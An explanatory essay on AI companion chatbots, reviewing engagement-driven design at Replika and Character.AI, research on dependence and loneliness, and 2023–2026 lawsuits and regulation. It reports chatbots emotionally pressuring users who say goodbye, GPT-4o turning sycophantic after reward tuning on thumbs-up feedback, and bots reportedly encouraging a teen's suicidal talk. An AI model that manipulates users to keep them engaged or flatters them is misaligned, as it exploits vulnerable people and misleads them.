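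Google's restraint also did not keep such chatbots off the market. De Freitas and Shazeer left the company in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both founders back.

### What Replika and Character.AI sold

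Replika came out in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages. Each user has one companion and chooses its name, looks and character. In November 2025, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and elsewhere recorded themselves using Replika and four similar apps (Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu) from sign-up to cancellation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

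New Replika users answered a long survey about what they wanted and about their mental health. They then met an animated figure in a room they could furnish. Replika also had a diary, in which the character appeared to record what it had done and thought while the user was away. Some entries seemed designed to get people to confide more. The app remembered what users told it, and a system of levels tracked the relationship. Bickmore and Picard had listed most of these techniques in 2005.

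Conversation with a Replika companion is free, but in early 2023 only subscribers, who paid about $70 a year, could make their companion a romantic partner instead of a friend. The app also has its own currency for buying things such as clothes for the character, and gave users some each day they opened it. The subscription offer appeared over a picture of the character, and the character expressed pleasure when a user bought it something. When the company removed erotic role play in 2023, many users reacted with something like grief, which suggests that they had formed a strong bond with the companion they were paying for.

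Character.AI's users write the characters themselves, giving each a name, a greeting and a description, and anyone can talk to the result. One person might talk to a detective, a dead philosopher and an invented boyfriend in the same evening. Users can pin messages for a character to keep in mind. From May 2023 the company sold a $9.99 monthly subscription that mainly bought faster replies and let subscribers skip the waiting room at busy times, so the people who talked most had the most reason to pay. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that such platforms earn money from conversation itself, so longer sessions and deeper dependence bring in more revenue.

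Other companies charged users at the moments when they would feel most attached. Paradot told a user that her character was forming memories and, when she clicked to see them, asked her to upgrade first. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described dialogue limits that cut off a conversation unless they paid. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that companies whose apps earn money from engagement have a reason to make users feel responsible for the character, a response Turkle saw in children with a broken Furby.

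### A test that counts only return visits

Companies choose between versions of a product with an A/B test, giving each version to a different random group of users and keeping whichever scores better. The following invented figures show how such a test can favour attachment without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company gives 10,000 new users a plain chatbot and another 10,000 a warmer one that uses their names, asks about their day and says it missed them.

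| Invented figures | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still using it after 30 days | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Of these, wish they could stop | 150 | 600 |
| Stopped because they no longer needed it | 500 | 300 |

If the company counts only return visits, it sees 3,000 for the plain version and 3,600 for the warm one, a gain of 20 per cent, and releases the warm version. It never learns about the last two rows. The warm version has 150 more contented users (3,000 against 2,850), which is a benefit, but it also has 450 more who wish they could stop. Another 500 people got what they needed from the plain version and went back to their friends, and the company counts them as lost customers.

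The company would make the same choice if the warm version had done only good, and it could not tell the difference. It will also repeat the test. If each month for a year it ships a version that brings back 5 per cent more people than the last, its return rate will rise by about 80 per cent, although no single change was large enough to worry anyone.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described how it increased user engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls being engaging and entertaining the critical quality to optimise in a social chatbot. The researchers trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. In the simplest version, the training data marked the last reply before someone left as bad and every earlier reply as good. The chatbot then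 drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer.

In a separate 30-day test, Chai compared three ways of training the scoring model with using no scoring model. Training it to predict whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6 per cent and raised the share of users still there on day 30 by 12.1 per cent. Training it to predict whether users would ask the chatbot to rewrite its reply lengthened conversations by only 3.6 per cent but raised the share remaining by 24.7 per cent. Combining both predictions raised that share by 30.3 per cent. Longer conversations therefore did not always mean that more users stayed, which is a point in favour of the XiaoIce team's preference for long-run measures. But both measures only count use, and Irvine and colleagues assumed that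 people who stay are enjoying themselves without asking users how they were. They cited Weizenbaum's 1966 paper but not his 1976 book.

### Saying goodbye

When users say goodbye to a chatbot, they tell the company that they want to leave, so farewells are a good place to check whether engagement matches what users want. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Daniel De Freitas of Character.AI) noticed that people often say goodbye to chatbots instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

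They then tested six popular apps. For each app they had a language model play the user in 200 short chats, exchange four messages, and announce that it was leaving. Two of the researchers read every reply and classified it. In five of the apps, 374 out of 1,000 replies (37.4 per cent) used some form of emotional pressure:

| App | Replies to a farewell that used emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
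| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the character talked as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

Flourish, the sixth app, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features. Its result shows that a companion app can say goodbye without pressing the user to stay. One app is too few to prove that the business model made the difference, though, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps even though its engineers had published exactly how they optimised for engagement. The audit also does not show that anyone wrote these lines on purpose. Language models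 learn from fiction, where lovers beg each other to stay, and users had created the characters that the researchers talked to on Character.AI. But a company that judges replies by whether users return has little reason to remove such lines, wherever they came from.

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply.

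People who stayed were not enjoying the conversation more, though a dashboard that counts messages would have recorded their replies as engagement. The researchers attributed their staying to curiosity in some cases and anger in others. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Users repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of these and were polite in over 40 per cent, as Reeves and Nass would have predicted. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

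The effect is small, a minute or so after a single paid session with a stranger, and the study did not test whether it adds up to harm over months. Its last experiment may be more important. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of these farewells and asked how likely they would be to give up the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The neutral reply scored 46, pleading 70, and grabbing the user by the arm 74, so crude manipulation does put customers off. But the hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply. Shneiderman trusted the market to reject human-like software because people found it irritating. This evidence suggests that a company that listens to complaints would drop the tactics people notice and keep the hint, which was the most effective.

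### Whether users choose it

The companies' defence is that adults choose these products and benefit from them. Replika advertises better mental well-being, and Paradot offers "support, companionship, solace". De Freitas and his colleagues had themselves reported that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness. The XiaoIce user who was waiting for a late train at night wrote that she knew it was a robot and was glad of it anyway. Adults spend whole weekends on novels and video games without anyone asking the publisher to justify the hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in October 2025, saying the company wanted to treat adults like adults.

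This is a serious argument, but it depends on customers knowing what they are buying. Rauh and colleagues counted 87 places where information in the five apps was unclear, missing, late, false or misleading, often about prices. Replika had 26 of them. Linky asked a user who wanted to cancel, "Why would you do that?" The researchers relied on their own judgement during a short trial, and they sometimes disagreed about whether something was manipulation or ordinary marketing.

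The defence also applies only to adults. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 per cent used one regularly.

The farewell experiment shows a more basic problem with companies citing long sessions as proof that people want their products. Most engagement metrics cannot separate users who want to stay from those who are trying to leave. Asking people directly would help, and a survey of former users a month after they left would cost a company with millions of customers very little.

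### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's ChatGPT was a general assistant, not a companion product, and most people used it for work and information. But in September 2023, OpenAI's head of safety publicly described an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's new voice, and in May 2024 the company launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond about as fast as a person.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August 2024, described the model's risks and the tests the company had run. Its section "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance" reported that some people in early testing had spoken to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and one had said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that such cases appeared benign but needed further study, as *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* reported. It thought that people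 might come to need less human company, which could help the lonely but also damage healthy relationships. It also wrote that the model's ability to remember details about its users created "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in AllSides, 2024).

In its system card, a safety document, OpenAI made the kind of admission critics had sought for decades and identified the right mechanism. The first subscribers had received the new voice nine days before the card came out, and OpenAI still extended it to all paying users in September. Unlike McCarthy in 1976, OpenAI could not say that the technology did not exist yet, but it too deferred the question, citing the need for more research. The card set no level of reliance at which the company would change the product. OpenAI did carry out some of the research, and in March 2025 it published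 studies of emotional use with the MIT Media Lab.

### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became more flattering, praising poor ideas and agreeing with whatever people said. Users shared screenshots, and Altman admitted that its personality had become annoying. The company changed the model's instructions that weekend as a stopgap and began to roll back the update on 28 April.

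OpenAI then explained what had happened in more detail than companies usually give. Language models are trained to score well on several reward signals, and for this update the company had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

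According to OpenAI, expert testers reported before the launch that the new ChatGPT model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that these A/B tests measured time spent and thumbs up or down. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes it as saying this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers'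 judgement.

The invented chatbot company above made the same kind of decision. OpenAI had more information, since it had testers as well as numbers from users, but the testers had a feeling, and managers understandably found it hard to stop a launch because of that.

The withdrawal took three days, whereas Microsoft's paperclip stayed on by default for four years. In both cases the company acted after users complained. The flattery was obvious enough to spread online in screenshots, much as the paperclip's interruptions were hard to miss. Milder flattery might have stayed in the product.

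OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and it had to rely on testers' judgement. This is close to what a critic of engagement metrics would have asked for, but testers can only judge what they notice in the days or weeks before a release, and the dependence that the system card described would take months of use to develop. OpenAI also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it now needed to treat this use with great care, though its own system card had described people bonding with the model nine months before.

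## What studies since 2023 found about the harms critics predicted

John McCarthy wanted to postpone the argument about machine therapists until somebody had built one. Fluent chatbots now exist, and since 2023 researchers have run the kind of study that Weizenbaum proposed but never carried out. Their results help to judge the simplest defence of the designers, that they were right to wait because the warnings were unproven.

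The critics made at least five predictions that a study can check:

- People will grow attached to a machine while knowing that it is one.
- Time with the machine will replace time with other people.
- Dependence will grow with use.
- Telling users that they are talking to a machine will not prevent these effects.
- People who are already lonely or unwell will fare worst.

### Attachment without a false belief

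In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, professing feelings or confiding in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very affectionate, and assigned participants to them at random.

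Each week the participants rated, out of 100, how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People with the warmer versions rated their sadness six points higher than people with the colder ones, and the gap widened over the month. At the end, participants could give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did, about twice the rate in a separate group who had talked to it only once.

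Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, at about 0.5 on the researchers' scale from −1 to +1, and the most affectionate version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they grew warmer each year. The typical 2025 model had already reached 0.28.

Sparrow had argued that people who love a robot dog must believe, at some level, that it loves them back. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, tested something close to this with survey answers from 467 people who used AI for company. They sorted the respondents into five profiles, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt intimately bonded with it. They found that users could feel deep companionship without believing the AI had a mind. Weizenbaum's observation that people get attached fits these users, but his word "delusional" does not.

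Most of Kirk's participants thought that AI was not conscious, but using a warm version for a month raised their belief that it was conscious by about five points out of 100, compared with using a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people with AI companions to chat once a week with a bot that had no designed character. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. People without companions might have responded differently, but the result suggests that removing a chatbot's persona, as Shneiderman wanted, would not stop experienced users from seeing it as a companion.

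### Time with machines and time with people

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study by Valerie Jones of 34 people over 50 who lived alone and were learning to use an Amazon Echo. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among people whose Echo could make video calls. One man called a niece he had not seen for a long time. Seeing her cheered him up, so his case is little evidence about whether a machine can be company.

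The benefit is harder to find over a period of weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial of nearly 300 first-year students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, some texted a fellow student they did not know, some chatted with a bot designed to be an ideal friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The comparison may have favoured human partners, because the students who texted each other had met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the bot remembered earlier chats.

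Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either with Replika or on word games. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. This is evidence against a large harm or a large benefit, but with only about ninety people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

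The best-known trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, was *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents against Shneiderman in 1997, co-wrote it. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

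On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. But every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The researchers also asked people at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal problems with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that among those given personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 per cent and for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Preferences hardly moved among those given impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, which may differ from what people did.

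The strongest evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who mostly used it for work. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. Half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not improve, and their working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

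The participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Still, their accounts suggest how the improvement happened. About one in thirteen people in the two-week group wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

Critics from Weizenbaum to Turkle feared that people would prefer a machine that seemed to care. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw less of one another partly because a machine was good at answering questions. If that is right, a chatbot with no name and no pretended feelings would have much the same effect, and meeting the critics' requests would not prevent it.

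The evidence for companion apps is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The study measured chatbot use and human contact in the same survey, so it could not show which came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Folk and Dunn's year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries found influence in both directions. Lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did became lonelier.

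### Dependence and the heaviest users

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned the topics and voices, but participants decided how long to talk, so the result may only reflect that lonely people talked more.

Alongside the trial, OpenAI published an analysis of its own platform, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). It used automated classifiers to search over three million conversations for signs such as affection or seeking support. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature showed most of these signs in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.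 Over time, most heavy users showed no change or fewer signs, while a small group showed more and more. So dependence does not grow steadily with use in everyone.

Kirk and colleagues gave everyone the same schedule of chatbot use, so participants did not choose how much to use it. They tracked how much each participant liked the chatbot and missed it. In 23 per cent of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

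The appeal of the warm versions faded too. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that compared the two in a short test would have picked the warm version for an advantage that mostly disappeared within a month. By then, the warm versions had produced no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

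Researchers do not agree on how to measure dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some researcher-devised questionnaires about addiction symptoms, such as craving and withdrawal, may not distinguish emotional from practical reliance. Someone who would struggle to do her job without ChatGPT could score as dependent without being fond of it. Kirk's measure avoids this problem because it asks about sadness, but a month is too short to show whether the pattern lasts.

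OpenAI's researchers expected voice to draw people in more than text. But in the trial, people who typed confided more, and after adjustment for time spent, they were lonelier and more dependent than those who spoke. This adjustment may make the voices look better than they are. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect.

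### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

People in these studies generally knew they were talking to software, and many became attached anyway. This supports the critics who doubted that disclosure would be enough. It does not settle whether repeated reminders help, though New York and California now require companion chatbots to give them.

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that rules requiring chatbots to remind users they are not human could backfire. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think people often confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage confiding, which deepens attachment. It might also sadden someone whose only support is the chatbot.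 In the worst case, they wrote, it could lead a suicidal person to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and no published trial seems to have compared users who get reminders with users who do not. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI replies can make people feel heard, but less so when the replies are labelled as AI. If a label reduces comfort, it may also reduce attachment, which could be good or bad depending on the user. Reminders might also work differently for the children Turkle heard about, who actually believed a person was inside the phone.

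Kirk's set-up would suit the kind of experiment that Weizenbaum and Jonathan Klein proposed. Researchers could show a reminder every ten minutes to half of the users of each version, then compare how sad the two groups were at parting and how much contact they had with other people.

### Who fares worst

Some findings support the prediction about vulnerable people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who attach strongly to others, and people who avoid their own emotions, were more likely to end the month lonely. Participants who had used companion apps before became more dependent. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for company, especially intensive users.

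Other results point the opposite way. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who were already dependent after the first week were less dependent at the end if they had the expressive voice instead of text.

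Differences between types of users explain some of the conflict. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) divided companion users into seven groups and found the most compulsive use in two of them. One group was lonely. The researchers called the other "Fulfilled Dependent Users", and *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes its members as less lonely but more prone to problematic use. Whether these users are harmed depends on whether dependence is bad in itself or only when it makes people unhappy. Questionnaire data can't settle that question. Similarly, Sahandi and Banks found that people who felt closer to their AI got a greater sense of care and belonging from it, but closeness was only weakly related to their overall loneliness.

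"Vulnerable" covers lonely people, anxious people, people with few friends and people who are severely ill, and the studies mostly examined the first three.

### The tally

| Prediction | Where it stands in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People attach to machines they know are machines | Holds | Kirk and colleagues, Sahandi and Banks |
| Use displaces human contact | Holds for heavy users of a general assistant, with a small effect; unproven for companion apps | Zhao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
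| Dependence grows with use | Fails as a general rule; holds for a minority | Kirk and colleagues, Phang and colleagues |
| Disclosure does not prevent attachment | Holds for simply knowing; untested for repeated reminders | Sahandi and Banks, UW-Milwaukee |
| Vulnerable people fare worst | Mixed | Fang and colleagues, *When loneliness amplifies the risk* |

Two older predictions are missing from the table. Weizenbaum thought that people who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mechanisms, and none of these trials measured that. Shneiderman feared that treating machines like people would lead to treating people like machines. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Kim and McGill that comes close to testing this. People were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers after watching a robot dance than after watching a robot move objects. This is a single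 experiment with a video, but it shows the objection was testable.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists eighteen traits that might do harm, such as the lack of any natural end to the relationship, and presents their effects as hypotheses for others to test.

### Small averages and rare disasters

All these trials report average effects, which are small in both directions. The cases that have reached the courts concern a few people who died or lost touch with reality, and a trial of a thousand people gives almost no information about events that rare. Even if none of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had suffered a crisis, the true rate could still have been as high as three in a thousand a month. Among the about 400 million people who used ChatGPT weekly when the trial came out, that could mean 1.2 million people a month.

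The trials also used short sessions, paid volunteers and close supervision. Kirk's team monitored participants for safety throughout. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night during a psychotic episode is very unlikely to be in the sample. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that such a person and a chatbot that agrees too readily can reinforce each other, and that users who depend on a chatbot emotionally may find it hard to tell when to doubt it. This would not show up in an average over mostly healthy people. To measure it, researchers would need hospital records, or a company willing to search its own logs for crises and publish the count.

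Companion products may therefore have caused some of the severe cases even though the average effects are small, but those cases do not show that most users come to harm. A product that is harmless to nearly everyone can still injure many people if enough people use it.

### Whether anyone could have found out sooner

McCarthy was right to the extent that some of this research had to wait for recent technology. Before the large language models of the 2020s, nobody could have adjusted a chatbot's warmth as precisely as Kirk did, and a 1975 study of ELIZA's users would have revealed little about people who talk to a fluent companion every night.

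Researchers could have done much of the remaining work earlier. The loneliness questionnaire that Guingrich and Graziano used dates from 1980, and the measure of social contact in the MIT and OpenAI trial dates from 1988. Timothy Bickmore's month-long trial of an exercise adviser, published in 2005, could have included both with almost no extra effort. XiaoIce had hundreds of millions of users by 2018, and Replika had been on sale for years before anyone ran a randomised trial comparing it with an activity without AI. Croes and Antheunis had people chat with a bot for several weeks in a study published in 2021, but without a comparison group.

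Money was not a serious obstacle to studies like these. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants $110 each, about $20,000 in all. OpenAI and MIT paid $100 to each person who finished, about $98,000 in all. Salaries and software cost more, but the $250,000 grant one university received from Amazon's 2022 socialbot competition would have covered participant payments for two trials the size of OpenAI and MIT's.

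Few institutions had a reason to pay for trials of companion programs. Companies wanted to know whether people came back, and they could see that in their own records for free. The critics were mostly philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists, who wrote books and did fieldwork but seldom ran trials. Psychiatrists ran trials, but of programs that claimed to treat an illness. Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body created in 2023, worked on Kirk's study. OpenAI helped run its own trial after its testers had bonded with GPT-4o, and the results came out six months after all paying users had access to the model's new voice.

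Outside researchers still cannot analyze users' conversations as OpenAI did with its three million. Hwang and colleagues say there are so few studies of people who use AI companions partly because researchers have limited access to companies' data. A company that says the harm is unproven may therefore be the only one able to test that claim.

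## Lawsuits, laws and product changes, 2023 to 2026

Early in February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It was probably the first time a regulator had acted against a companion chatbot. The Garante's worry resembled Weizenbaum's. It argued that a program designed to affect people's moods was a risk to children and to emotionally fragile adults. Data protection law does not forbid affecting people's moods, so the order relied on Luka's lack of age checks and on the rule that a child cannot make the contract that Luka cited as its permission to use personal data. German officials had likewise banned the Cayla doll under a law written for a different purpose.

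Within days, Replika's characters stopped answering erotic messages in every country. The Garante's order may well have contributed, since it had objected to sexual replies to children, but journalists had also just reported complaints that Replika was sexually harassing users. In March, after weeks of protest, Luka restored erotic role play for everyone who had joined before February. In April 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

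### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes how he withdrew to his bedroom, left the school basketball team and spent his snack money on the $9.99 subscription. A therapist saw him five times without knowing about the app. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which told him it loved him and brought up suicide again after he had mentioned it. This is his family's account, which no jury has tested.

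Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product. Under strict product liability, someone injured by a defective design does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The lawyers objected to specific design choices. Three dots appeared while a character was supposedly typing, although software does not pause to think in that way. Characters stammered and wrote "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. The lawyers said that the company did not have to do any of this, and that safer designs would have cost little or nothing more.

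The lawyers also borrowed a distinction from Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, between human-like features that make a technology more useful and those that add little except the power to deceive. Ben Shneiderman had asked designers for decades to leave out the second kind, but the lawyers were asking a court to make a company pay for including them.

The lawyers relied heavily on a claim of deception. They alleged that the company wanted customers to believe the characters were human, and that Sewell was too young to understand that they were not. Many adults grow attached to chatbots without believing they are human, and proving what Sewell had believed before he died would have been difficult. The defective design claim did not depend on his beliefs, because a feature can foreseeably hurt people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

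The lawyers also pointed out that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, and argued that the founders therefore knew the risks when they left to build a similar one.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected that argument for the time being on 21 May 2025.

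Conway first agreed that Character.AI could invoke its customers' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men whom the law stopped from buying beer. The chatbot had no rights of its own because it is not a person. But the company still had to show that its characters' output was speech, and it had mostly compared them to video games and social media. Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembled either. The Supreme Court protects games because people use characters, plots and dialogue to communicate ideas. In 2024 Justice Amy Coney Barrett had wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to that case, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage.

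Conway ruled that the app counted as a product where the harm Garcia alleged came from its design, but not where it came from the ideas its characters expressed. Her examples of design included missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms. This meant a jury could find human-like design defective, although at this stage Conway had to assume that everything Garcia alleged was true.

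Free-speech groups disliked the ruling. FIRE, a civil liberties group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that she got it wrong. EFF, a digital rights organisation that submitted a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that people make expressive choices when they build and prompt a chatbot. If the output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

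That last point is strong, and Conway's division between design and ideas answers only part of it. A court can penalise fake typing dots without restricting anyone's opinions. But when a companion tells a lonely user "I love you", the sentence is both the content of the conversation and the feature the company is selling, so it is hard to say whether it counts as design or ideas.

No higher court has settled the question in this case. Character.AI could not automatically appeal, and in January 2026 the company and Google settled with Garcia and several other families before any trial. The main bill in Congress, the GUARD Act, would keep AI companions away from minors. According to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*, a Senate committee passed it unanimously after hearing from bereaved parents.

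### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a clearer notice that its characters were not real people, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to the model that minors talked to. Families in Texas sued that December, one of them on behalf of a 17-year-old autistic boy who had started cutting himself. A chatbot had told him that his parents "didn't deserve to have kids" after they limited his screen time. The company then announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

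The biggest change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Afterwards they could still make videos and stories with characters. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators as reasons.

OpenAI moved on a similar timetable. In August 2025, before it faced a lawsuit over a death, it added reminders to take a break and wrote that it did not judge ChatGPT by how long people used it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued the company on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It released parental controls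 at the end of September, and in January 2026 it began to estimate from people's behaviour whether they were under 18. Adults wrongly classed as minors could prove their age with a photograph or an identity document.

In October 2025 OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The GPT-4o system card had described this risk fourteen months earlier but set no limit. OpenAI's research with MIT probably helped it design the test. Still, OpenAI decides what counts as reliance and how much is acceptable.

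On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm and how they made money from engagement. The Commission can demand such information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and the inquiry could not itself make a company change a product.

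| What came first | What the company did | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, February 2023 | Replika dropped erotic role play | Days |
| Protests by Replika users, February 2023 | Replika restored it for earlier users | About six weeks |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI added notices and changed its model for minors | Same day |
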